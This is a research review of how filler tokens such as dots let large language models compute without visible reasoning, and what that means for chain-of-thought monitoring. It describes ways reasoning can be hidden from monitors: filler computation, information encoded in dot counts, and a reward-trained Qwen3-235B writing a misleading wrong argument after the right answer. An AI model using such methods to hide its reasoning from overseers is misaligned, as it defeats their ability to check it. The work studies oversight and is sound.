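Brauer and colleagues measured attention from DeepSeek V3's answer position on 100 one-fact additions, such as the Mozart question. In every condition, 70 to 90% of it goes to the instructions and worked examples. Without filler, attention to the question peaks at 15.8%, in layer 40. With filler, attention to the question is only 3 to 4% in that layer, while the filler receives 13% with 10 dots and 18% with 100.

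The dots in turn put 5 to 12% of their attention on the question in the middle layers, and late dots put about 20% on earlier ones. Information can therefore travel from the question to the dots and then to the answer.

Computation at the filler positions requires this route, but the route's existence doesn't show that such computation happens. Any row of tokens between the question and the answer would draw some attention, even if it did nothing useful. The contents of the filler's hidden states are better evidence.

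### Reading the hidden states

The logit lens, which Bharadwaj used on small 3SUM models, can read those contents. A transformer normally turns only its last hidden state into token scores, by rescaling it and multiplying it by a matrix $W_U$. The lens applies the same two operations to hidden states from earlier layers and other positions:

$$\text{lens}(h_k^{(\ell)}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_k^{(\ell)})\big).$$

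Brauer and colleagues kept only the numeric tokens and checked whether the highest-ranked one matched a step of the calculation. In one of their examples, the answer is the sum of the atomic numbers of iridium and bromine, 77 + 35 = 112. The model got it wrong when it answered immediately and right with filler.

The table shows where each kind of value is easiest to read in DeepSeek V3, which has about 60 layers. It covers the 244 of 1,000 two-fact additions that the model answered correctly with 10 dots.

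| Value | In the example | Best position | Best layer | Top-ranked number in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fact | 77 | The label "Filler:", just before the dots | 50 | 78.7% of questions |
| Second fact | 35 | One of the dots | 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | 112 | The answer position | 59 | 88.5% |

The order fits the rule that information can move between positions only by also moving up a layer. A fact present at a dot in layer 50 can reach the answer position in layer 51, which leaves several layers for the addition. The lens is unreliable in early layers, though, so the model may have recalled the facts sooner in a form the lens cannot read.

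The two facts are better evidence of computation at the filler positions than the sum is. By layer 59 the answer position is about to produce the output, so it is unsurprising that it holds the right sum when the answer is right.

Without filler, the two facts are only weakly readable at the answer position and are not stored in separate places. This resembles London and Kanade's suggestion that extra positions help with parity by providing places to store intermediate results.

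When the model answers wrongly, both facts can still be read from the filler, but the sum usually cannot. Pooling all the filler positions, Brauer and colleagues found the sum among the two highest-ranked numbers for 21.7% of correct answers and 2.0% of wrong ones. On the questions it gets wrong, the model seems to recall both numbers but fail to add them.

When the model writes a chain of thought for the equation problems, each value becomes readable just before the model writes it. With 25 dots, the values are spread across the filler but appear in the same order, from lower layers to higher ones, as when the model answers immediately. As the theory would predict, the dots seem to widen the model's ordinary single pass rather than act as a silent chain of thought. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from averaged heatmaps for one task.

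Brauer and colleagues checked whether these readings were an artefact of their method. Kimi K2 showed the same general pattern, as did counting filler and a longer row of 50 dots. They had compressed DeepSeek V3 to about 4 bits per parameter. The original 8-bit version gave similar results, except that the second fact's best position moved by four places. A different lens, which estimates how a change in a hidden state would affect later layers, found the same best positions and layers for all three values, with accuracies within two points.

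### Copying filler states between questions

A number that can be read from the filler's stored states may still not affect the answer. To test whether the model uses the information in those states, Brauer and colleagues copied them from one question into another.

At every layer, a transformer stores two vectors for each position. The key determines how much attention later positions give that position, and the value is the information they receive. These vectors make up the KV cache. Replacing them at the filler positions replaces everything the answer position can read from the filler, while the question stays in place.

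For one-fact addition, the test works like this:

1. The model processes a donor question, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. The answer is 128.
2. It processes a target question with the same added number, such as the atomic number of silicon plus 93. The answer is 107.
3. The researchers overwrite the target's stored filler vectors with the donor's, in every layer.
4. The model predicts the target's answer, and the researchers check how highly it ranks 128 among all possible next tokens.

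Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the typical rank of the donor's answer rose from 96 to 11. The model gave the donor's answer in 13% of all cases, and in 22% of the cases where it had originally answered the donor question correctly and the target question incorrectly. Complete swaps may be rare because the answer position can still attend directly to the target question, so it receives conflicting information.

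The result also holds when the model has to calculate the intermediate value rather than recall it. On 409 pairs of equation problems, the donor's answer rose from rank 236 to 15. The model changed its answer on 34.7% of pairs but gave the donor's answer on only 6.4%, so the transplant more often disrupted the calculation than replaced its result with the donor's.

Foreign states might still merely disturb the model, so Brauer and colleagues ran a separate experiment on two-fact addition. They used 50 dots, which made 53 filler positions with the label and other formatting. They chose pairs of questions that shared one element and differed in the other, and used the lens to find the filler positions that held the differing fact. A position counted if the fact was the top-ranked number there in more than 15% of questions at some layer.

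| Copied positions | Rise in rank, first fact differs | Rise in rank, second fact differs |
|---|---|---|
| All 53 | 70 places | 58 places |
| Only those that hold the differing fact | 65 places (12 positions) | 49 places (16 positions) |
| Only the others | 12 places (41 positions) | 12 places (37 positions) |

For the first fact, 12 positions recovered 93% of the full effect. The other 41 moved the donor's answer by only 12 places and never produced a complete swap. General damage would not be confined in this way to the positions where the lens had already found the number. (The rows don't add up to the total because the effects of different positions interact.)

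These transplants are the strongest evidence that DeepSeek V3 computes something about the question at its filler positions and uses it. But every transplant used prompts that contain filler, so the results don't show how much of the accuracy gain comes from that computation. A model could use the dots for a calculation that it would have done equally well without them.

### A gain without access to the question

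Baherwani and colleagues also tested the computation account by blocking attention. Qwen3-235B multiplied four-digit numbers with no worked examples in the prompt, scoring 57.3% without filler and 60.9% with counting filler. When they blocked the counting filler from attending to anything before it, including the question, the model scored 60.7%.

The blocked filler has the same hidden states for every question, so it cannot contain any work on the multiplication. Its benefit must come from a cue or from shifted positions and attention.

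A gain of 3.6 points on 1,000 problems is small, but two other results support it. The log-probability of the correct answer, a more sensitive measure than accuracy, rose by 0.63 with ordinary filler and 0.64 with blocked filler. In another set of runs, accuracy rose from 41.8% to 47.2% with filler and 48.8% with blocked filler. Scores without filler differ by about 15 points between the two sets of runs, so the set-up strongly affects accuracy on this task.

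They also blocked the filler tokens from attending to one part of the prompt at a time. In the prompts without examples, no single block removed the gain. The largest drop, from 50.8% to 48.1%, came from stopping the filler tokens from attending to one another. In prompts with ten examples, random numbers added only about 1 to 4 points, too little to show which part mattered.

A model also cannot work on a question in filler that comes before it, but such filler gave Opus 4.5 no consistent gain and did not help on Brauer and colleagues' tasks. Either the models differ, or tokens between the question and the answer can help by their presence alone.

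### The best filler depends on the prompt

For Qwen3-235B on multiplication, the choice of filler tokens matters a great deal when the prompt has no worked examples (zero-shot). This suggests that filler does more than provide room to compute. Baherwani and colleagues found that the fillers that helped most in zero-shot prompts were the worst in prompts with ten examples (10-shot), and vice versa.

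The reversal fits the cue explanation. Without examples, only the filler and a short instruction indicate what kind of answer comes next, and a row of random numbers may make this less clear. Ten examples make the format clear, and the fillers' results then differ so little that much of their ranking may be noise.

At one filler length, all 17 kinds of filler helped when the prompt had ten examples, by an average of 2.1 points with a standard deviation of 0.5. The gain hardly depended on which tokens were used, which would be expected if it came from extra computation, although shifted attention could also produce this pattern.

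Format effects can also be far larger than any gain from computation. Qwen3.5-397B scored 0% on multiplication without examples but scored high with ten. Word fillers undid this improvement by making the model drop the short answer format. Baherwani and colleagues mixed animal names into the Fibonacci filler to find how many it took to disrupt the format. When at least a quarter of the filler tokens were animal names, the outputs became so long that the server timed out. These results concern losses, but they show that filler can change how a model answers as well as what it computes.

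### Swapping one filler's states for another's

Baherwani and colleagues then compared two fillers inside Qwen3-235B on a third task, counting the variables in a piece of code. Animal names helped a lot there and Fibonacci numbers only a little. They used activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. In a run with Fibonacci filler, they replaced the residual stream at all the filler positions with the one from a run with animal filler, at one of the model's 94 layers. They measured the share of the gap that this closed:

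$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{Fibonacci}}{\text{animals} - \text{Fibonacci}}.$$

| Patched layer | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 1.11 |
| 30 | 1.14 |
| 40 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 60 | 0.40 |
| 70 | −0.13 |
| 80 | −0.07 |
| 90 | −0.06 |

The patch closed more than 90% of the gap up to layer 30, and Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit begins in the early layers. At layer 0, however, the residual stream is still close to the token's starting vector, so patching there is nearly the same as changing the filler in the prompt, and we should expect high recovery. They add that early states may steer later computation without containing a useful result.

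Patching the filler's states helps less after layer 30 and no longer helps by layer 70, which suggests that later positions have already received the information they use from those states. Patching a single position did not help at any layer, so the benefit is spread across the filler tokens.

The order of the tokens mattered as well. Fifty animal tokens followed by fifty Fibonacci tokens kept most of the benefit, but the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci tokens alone. This is plausible with causal attention, because every later filler token can attend to the early ones.

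Linear probes gave similar results. They were trained to predict the correct answer from the filler's average hidden state, and at layer 75 their accuracy was 70.0% with animals as filler and 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers (chance is 20%). The reported percentages are all consistent with a test of 150 questions, which would give each a standard error of about 4 points. The gap at layer 75 is probably real, but smaller gaps may not be. Probe accuracy also does not show whether the model uses the answer information in those hidden states.

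### Gains from shifted activations

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, studied a related effect by inserting a row of slashes between the system prompt (the general instructions at the start) and the question. Under the causal rule, the slashes cannot attend to the question, so the model cannot compute on the question at those positions. The models then wrote out their solutions as usual, so the gains were not in immediate answers.

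Averaged over five runs, the slashes raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 0.3 to 2.6 points across six models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues trace the gain to the first layer. The slashes take a share of the attention there, which scales down what each word of the question receives from the rest of the prompt. Because the slashes are identical, they also add nearly the same vector everywhere:

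$$\text{output}_{\text{new}} = \lambda \cdot \text{output}_{\text{old}} + b.$$

If the slashes receive a tenth of the attention, $\lambda$ is 0.9 and $b$ is a tenth of the slash's value vector. This changes the input to the feed-forward stage, so fewer of its activations (the outputs of its non-linear step) are near zero and more are large. Digits and operators have many near-zero activations, and Shi and colleagues suggest that strengthening these activations improves mathematical reasoning.

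To test this, they removed the slashes and pushed a share of the near-zero activations outward by random amounts.

| Model | Test | Unchanged | With slashes | Activations changed directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 72.4% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 24.4% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 43.0% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AIME 2024 | 11.1% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

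Changing the activations directly gave gains of a similar size, which supports the idea that tokens can help by shifting activations alone. The evidence is weak, though, because the gains are small. On MATH-500, one point is five problems, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. Llama's score without slashes is 41.8%, 43.0% or 35.4% in different parts of the paper, a wider spread than any of the gains. When Shi and colleagues compared slashes with question marks, they tried several lengths and reported the best for each, which favours the filler.

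The theory also has a gap. The paper first argues that the slashes push every word in roughly one direction, but its proof treats the added vector as random noise with an average of zero. A constant push would not raise the variance of the activations as the proof requires.

This mechanism probably does not explain the gains in DeepSeek V3 or Opus 4.5, because filler before the question barely helped those models. Shi and colleagues found the opposite pattern on placement. Slashes at the end of the input cut accuracy to 0% because the model repeated them. Their prompts evidently gave the model no clear sign that an answer should follow, whereas the other experiments used worked examples and an "Answer:" label to signal this.

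The evidence that computation at the filler tokens causes the gain therefore comes mainly from DeepSeek V3 on recall and short equations, while the evidence for other causes comes from Qwen3-235B and smaller models on other tasks. The obvious next test is to stop the filler tokens from attending to the question in DeepSeek V3 on the equations, where filler added 30 points. If computation at those tokens causes the gain, most of the gain should disappear.

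### Controls for a filler experiment

The errors below have all either appeared in these experiments or been ruled out by one of them.

| Control | Error it catches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill "Answer:" after the filler | Visible reasoning that inflates the filler score | Opus 4.5's arithmetic score with filler fell from 67% to 57–58% with this control |
| Use the same problems and the same server in every condition | Differences between test runs that look like uplift | Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on one server and 99.3% on another, both without filler |
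| Vary the number of worked examples | Treating a reaction to an unfamiliar format as a general effect | Random numbers lowered Qwen3-235B's score without examples and raised it with ten |
| Count answers in the wrong format | Mistaking a change of format for lost ability | Animal names took Qwen3.5-397B to almost 0% |
| Match fillers by tokens, not by words | Crediting the content of a filler with the effect of its length | "Pause" is one token, but a large Fibonacci number is several |
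| Choose the filler on one set of problems and test it on another | Rewarding the luckiest of many fillers | Shi and colleagues reported the best length for each filler |
| Leave out any mention of the filler in the instructions | Gains from following a hint | Opus 4.5 scored 80.7% with the hint and 80.8% without |
| Put the filler before the question | Gains that come only from a longer prompt | Opus 4.5 gained little this way and far more with filler after the question |
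| Block the filler from attending to the question | Counting a cue or an attention shift as computation | Qwen3-235B kept its zero-shot gain on multiplication |
| Compare what the lens finds with the values from a different question | Numbers that the lens would find for any question | In the equations, the key value was among the top five numbers in 94.8% of cases, against 1.3% for a different question |
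| Copy filler states from another question, at the positions that matter and at the rest | Information that the model holds but doesn't use, and general disturbance | The donor's answer rose 65 places with 12 chosen positions and 12 places with the other 41 |
| Score single answers as well as the best of several | Mistaking more varied guesses for better ones | Qwen3-235B's reinforcement learning runs improved the best of eight answers but barely improved single ones |

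## What the results imply about reasoning that cannot be read

DeepSeek V3 can recall two atomic numbers and add them while writing only dots. This matters to people who supervise AI systems by checking their written reasoning, either themselves or with a second model, for signs of mistakes or bad intent. How much it matters depends on what they need the text for.

### Legible, faithful and monitorable

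A chain of thought is legible if a person can read it as an account of how the model reached its answer. It is faithful if that account is accurate. It is monitorable if an observer can use it to detect what they are looking for, so monitorability depends on the observer as well as the text.

Legible reasoning can be unfaithful, so a reader can follow every step and still not learn why the model chose its answer. As Brauer and colleagues recount, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that when the worked examples in a prompt contain a feature that biases the answer, models write plausible reasoning that doesn't mention the feature.

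Text can also be monitorable without being legible to the person who asked the question. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, count reasoning as legible only if it is in the same language as the prompt. They found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, occasionally switches to Chinese, which a monitor that reads Chinese could follow just as well.

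A monitor can succeed even when nobody knows whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave a small DeepSeek model exam questions with and without a misleading hint. Without the hint, the model correctly linked Pope Urban II's remarks about Jerusalem to pilgrimage, but it switched to the reconstruction of trade routes when the prompt claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. A monitor with access to the reasoning and the correct answer identified whether the model's answer had changed in all 22 test cases. A rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the reasoning may have contributed nothing. Seven attempts to find where in the model the hint acts failed.

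In the other experiment, the same model analysed code for security flaws, and the monitor did badly. In one case, the model claimed that null characters inside some text would make a program underestimate how much memory the text needs and then write past the end of that memory. This cannot happen, because the functions that measure and copy the text both stop at the first null character. A jury of three OpenAI models accepted the explanation, although it had the code and the reference answer. Two human reviewers rejected it. Over 59 cases, the jury agreed with the human reviewer 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have agreed 53% of the time.

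The security reasoning had some connection to what the model computed. When Li and colleagues removed a pattern in the hidden states associated with spotting a flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 of the 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns. They treat this as evidence relevant to faithfulness but do not claim that any particular explanation was faithful.

A row of dots is not legible, and an observer can learn only that the dots are there. It isn't exactly unfaithful, because it contains no account of how the model reached its answer.

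### The argument from hidden computation

Pfau and colleagues used their 3SUM results to raise a concern about checking models by their outputs. Their argument has four steps:

1. Extra tokens can carry computation that their text does not show.
2. Language models may come to use tokens in this way.
3. Readable text therefore does not guarantee that the model's reasoning is in it.
4. Checking outputs is therefore not enough. This applies to most methods for making models behave as intended, because they rate or compare what the model writes.

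The evidence for the first premise, that models can use filler tokens for hidden computation, is good. Small models solved 3SUM with dots, and copying the filler's stored vectors from another question shifted DeepSeek V3's answers towards that question's answer. But an improvement from filler does not by itself show hidden computation, since Qwen3-235B kept its gain on multiplication even when its filler could not attend to the question. The premise has to be tested separately for each model and task.

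The second premise was a prediction in 2024. A year earlier, Lanham and colleagues had found that filler dots did not improve a large model's performance. Several large models now perform better with filler tokens, though they are not known to have been trained to use them.

In these experiments, however, the researchers either inserted the filler or prompted the model to write it. The experiments therefore show that some models can use filler, but not that they would choose it over written reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues also found that filler helped Claude Opus 4.5 meet a side condition that its answers never stated, with no loss of accuracy on the main task. They present this as a capability and do not claim that filler lets a model evade a monitor in a realistic case of misbehaviour.

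The third step follows from the first two, and a single counterexample disproves a guarantee. Turpin and colleagues had already found one without using filler. The filler experiments show that a model can also leave out the steps of a calculation, not just the reasons for a choice.

It is less clear that a model could do hidden work while writing a coherent argument about something else. Pfau and colleagues expect any text to serve as filler if it takes little computation to write and comes before something harder. But a coherent argument takes more computation to write than a row of dots, so it leaves less capacity for hidden work. Baherwani and colleagues did not test ordinary reasoning text as filler. When they rewarded Qwen3-235B for moving its work on one question into its reasoning about another, it earned the reward in other ways.

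The last step is correct if it means that outputs alone cannot show how a model reasoned, but checking outputs is still useful. A reviewer can confirm that the atomic numbers of iridium and bromine add up to 112 without knowing how the model got the answer. Hidden computation is a bigger problem when the reasons matter, for example when a model could take the same action either to help its user or to mislead them.

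A monitor can also be useful without catching everything. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) accept that reading chains of thought will miss some misbehaviour, but recommend it as one of several safety measures.

### Recovering values from the hidden states

Brauer and colleagues reply that reasoning can still be readable when it is absent from the text, because whoever runs the model can also inspect its hidden states. They developed a method for recovering the intermediate values of a calculation without training a classifier or supplying the correct values.

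The method starts from the logit lens, which converts a hidden state into probabilities for the next token:

1. Run the model on a set of questions and save the residual stream at every layer and every filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens to the second half of the layers. For each token, subtract its average probability at that layer and position across all the questions, and keep the 30 tokens with the highest scores.
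3. For each question, add up every token's scores over all layers and filler positions, and keep the top 50 tokens.
4. Give the list and its scores to another language model, the judge, and ask which numbers or concepts the first model was thinking about.

Write $p_e(t \mid \ell, k)$ for the probability that the lens gives token $t$ on question $e$, at layer $\ell$ and filler position $k$. With $N$ questions, steps 2 and 3 compute approximately

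$$S_e(t) = \sum_{\ell,k}\Big[\,p_e(t \mid \ell,k) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e'=1}^{N} p_{e'}(t \mid \ell,k)\Big].$$

The subtraction removes tokens that score highly on every question. Suppose "Answer" has a probability of 0.30 at some position on every question, while "77" has 0.12 on the iridium question and 0.01 on average. "Answer" then scores 0 and "77" scores 0.11.

Subtraction raised the stronger judge's success on two-fact addition from 74% to 82% when the filler was dots. But when the filler was counting, it sometimes lowered the weaker judge's success, because digits are common at every filler position and subtraction suppresses them even when they are part of the calculation.

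One of the lists in Brauer and colleagues' paper begins with the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "filler", "93" and a Chinese phrase for "number five". "Np" and "Californ" appear further down. The question evidently asked for the sum of the atomic numbers of boron (5) and neptunium (93, symbol Np). That sum is 98, and "Californ" may come from californium, which is element 98.

The judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not see the question or the model's answer. The table gives the share of correctly answered questions on which the method found the intermediate value, or both values for two-fact addition. "No judge" means that a value counted as found if it was one of the two highest-ranked tokens of the right type.

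| Task | Model | No judge | Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Two-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Two-fact addition | Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| Letter position | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter position | Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

The method recovered the values in 82–94% of cases with the better judge and in 35–85% without one. The judge succeeded about 1% of the time when given a list from a different question, so it was not simply guessing from the type of task. The method also worked on Kimi K2.5, a model trained to reason in writing, where it found both numbers in 80.6% of two-fact additions without a judge.

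On two-fact addition with DeepSeek V3, removing everything except numbers from the lists cut the success rate of Sonnet, the judge, from 82.3% to 36.4%. Keeping the words but replacing the two correct numbers with random ones cut it to 39.2%. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge chooses among numbers already in the list instead of working them out itself.

But if Sonnet still named both numbers 39% of the time when neither was in the list, it must often have inferred them from the names of the elements. Those names are in the question, so finding them at the filler positions shows that the model read the question there, not that it recalled the atomic numbers. The results without a judge are therefore better evidence of hidden calculation. The equations are the cleanest test because their meaningless variable names give the judge nothing to infer from, and the judge added almost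 nothing to those results.

The method can also help diagnose wrong answers. On questions about the last letter of a capital city, the method without a judge found the city less often when the model answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly (48% against 58% for DeepSeek V3, and 42% against 57% for Kimi K2). On some of the questions they got wrong, the models had probably failed to recall the city.

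### What the method cannot recover

Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose intermediate values can be named, such as numbers, cities or elements. A plan or an intention to deceive may not correspond to any single token. The researchers suggest that a capable judge might infer one from related words in the list, but they did not test this. The lens also misses computation in the model's attention patterns, or in parts of the hidden state that do not affect the token scores.

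The method doesn't need labels, but it relies on some knowledge of the task. The judge's instructions for two-fact addition specify that there are two numbers to find. The subtraction step needs many questions with the same layout, which an investigator looking at one suspicious answer would not have.

Nothing in these models' training rewarded hiding what they were computing. Training could in principle produce a model whose hidden states look harmless through the lens, and it is an open question whether a better method could still decode them. Korbak and colleagues make a similar point about written reasoning, which a model might learn to disguise if training penalises what it reveals.

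The method also needs the model's full hidden states. Outsiders can get these for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 but not for Claude, Gemini or GPT, so only the developers of those models could apply the method to them.

### Tasks that still need written steps

Filler tokens add positions but no serial steps, which is why transformers with polynomially many dots stay within TC0. If each dependent step of a calculation takes two layers, a 60-layer model could complete about 30 steps in one pass, whether it had ten dots or ten thousand. For longer calculations, it would have to write intermediate results in the text.

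Korbak and colleagues base their case for monitoring chains of thought on this limit. They argue that a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory when a task is hard enough, and that people can usually understand this reasoning because models learn to write from human text. They distinguish needing to reason this way from a propensity to think out loud, which a model could lose or override.

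Another 2025 paper, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, by Emmons, Jenner and others, supports this with experiments. It argues that written reasoning may be a justification added afterwards on easy tasks but is part of the computation on hard ones. A model that has to write down its steps struggles to hide them from a monitor without substantial help.

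The size of the gains from filler also limits the concern about unreadable reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues describe them as small compared with the gains from a written chain of thought on the same problems. Filler nearly matched a chain of thought on Pfau and colleagues' 2SUM-Transform, but those models had been trained on the task.

These arguments apply only to tasks that need written steps, and with filler, some tasks no longer need them. DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of the equation problems with an immediate answer and 61% with filler, so roughly 30% of the problems no longer required visible working. Korbak and colleagues expect still fewer tasks to need written steps as models become able to do more complex reasoning in their hidden states. They also point out that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

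The limit on serial steps applies to each stretch between meaningful tokens rather than to a whole task, so a model that writes a lot of text during a long task could do a short hidden calculation before each sentence. Korbak and colleagues warn that a chain of thought may contain only harmless reasoning while the incriminating reasoning stays hidden. Filler experiments on short problems do not show that any model does this, but they suggest that the hidden reasoning could be nontrivial.

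Korbak and colleagues call monitoring a "new and fragile" opportunity because developers could lose it without meaning to. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers may let the written reasoning drift away from ordinary language. Training a model to write shorter or more acceptable reasoning may make that reasoning reflect its decisions less accurately. Designs like Coconut, which feed hidden states back into the model, could remove the need to write out steps.

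Baherwani and colleagues also describe commercial pressures toward hidden computation, which is cheaper to run and harder for competitors to copy by training on a model's outputs.

### What developers report about monitoring

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asked developers to measure how monitorable their models are and publish the results. They suggested that a developer might return to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became harder to monitor during training.

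Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure how much of a model's reasoning people can read. A language model scores each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. A chain made only of filler tokens scores 0 for coverage. The researchers scored only chains that led to correct answers on hard problems, because the model probably needed the written steps to solve them.

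| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

Coverage should fall if a model starts to solve hard problems with filler, so developers could use a drop as an early warning. The test would not detect hidden work on easier problems, which it leaves out, or a model that writes out a complete solution but reaches its answer in some other way. Emmons and colleagues present the scores as a measure of default behaviour and recommend separate tests for models that try to evade monitoring.

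Guan and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that longer chains of thought tend to be easier to monitor. In 2026, other researchers reported that models also have less control over what they write in longer chains.

Outsiders often cannot repeat such tests because they don't have the model's full reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compares seven reasoning models. The monitor received the complete reasoning of four, but only summaries for the three Claude 4.5 models, because Anthropic's interface returns only those. Li and colleagues warn that a summary may leave out hesitation and self-correction, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. A summary would probably also leave out a row of dots, so a user might not know the model had written any.

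### Repeated questions, wrong steps and chosen lengths

A copy of the question is readable and accurate, but it doesn't explain how the model reached its answer. By the definitions of Emmons and colleagues, it should score highly for legibility but 0 for coverage, because it contains none of the necessary steps. It is also less conspicuous than a row of dots, since people often restate a question before they answer it. A monitor would catch it by checking whether the text supports the answer, but not by looking only for strange text.

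A model that writes wrong steps but gives the right answer may have worked out the answer in its hidden states, made a slip only in the writing, or guessed. The coverage score cannot separate these causes, and it does not penalise contradictory text as long as the necessary reasoning appears somewhere. A better test is to change the written steps and see whether the answer changes. If the answer never changes, the steps probably did not produce it.

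To encourage right answers after wrong steps, Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus the probability that an untrained copy of the model would reach the same answer from the written reasoning. In one learned strategy, the model wrote the correct answer early, followed it with a word such as "wait" and then argued for a wrong conclusion. It gave the early answer as its final one, while the wrong argument misled the untrained copy. The text still contains the correct answer, so it is a weaker form of hidden reasoning than a row of dots.

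A model that chooses how many dots to write can encode information in the number. Choosing a length between 1 and 32 dots conveys $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits. One ordinary token from DeepSeek V3's vocabulary of about 129,000 can convey up to 17 bits, so a row of dots carries much less information than a written sentence. Choosing the count still adds some serial depth, because the model can use the result of one pass through its layers as input to the next. An observer can count the dots without knowing what the number means.

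Kimi K2.5 sometimes wrote the wrong number of dots on the equation problems. These were probably mistakes, but Brauer and colleagues did not test whether the number of dots depended on the problem.

When a model chooses its own filler, the filler could carry information. A list of "random" numbers, for example, could contain a partial result. Researchers can check by replacing the model's filler with a fixed sequence. If accuracy falls, the length or content of the original filler was probably carrying information. After training on multiplication, Qwen3-235B scored about the same with random numbers it wrote itself as with random numbers that Baherwani and colleagues supplied, so there was no sign that its own numbers contained hidden information.
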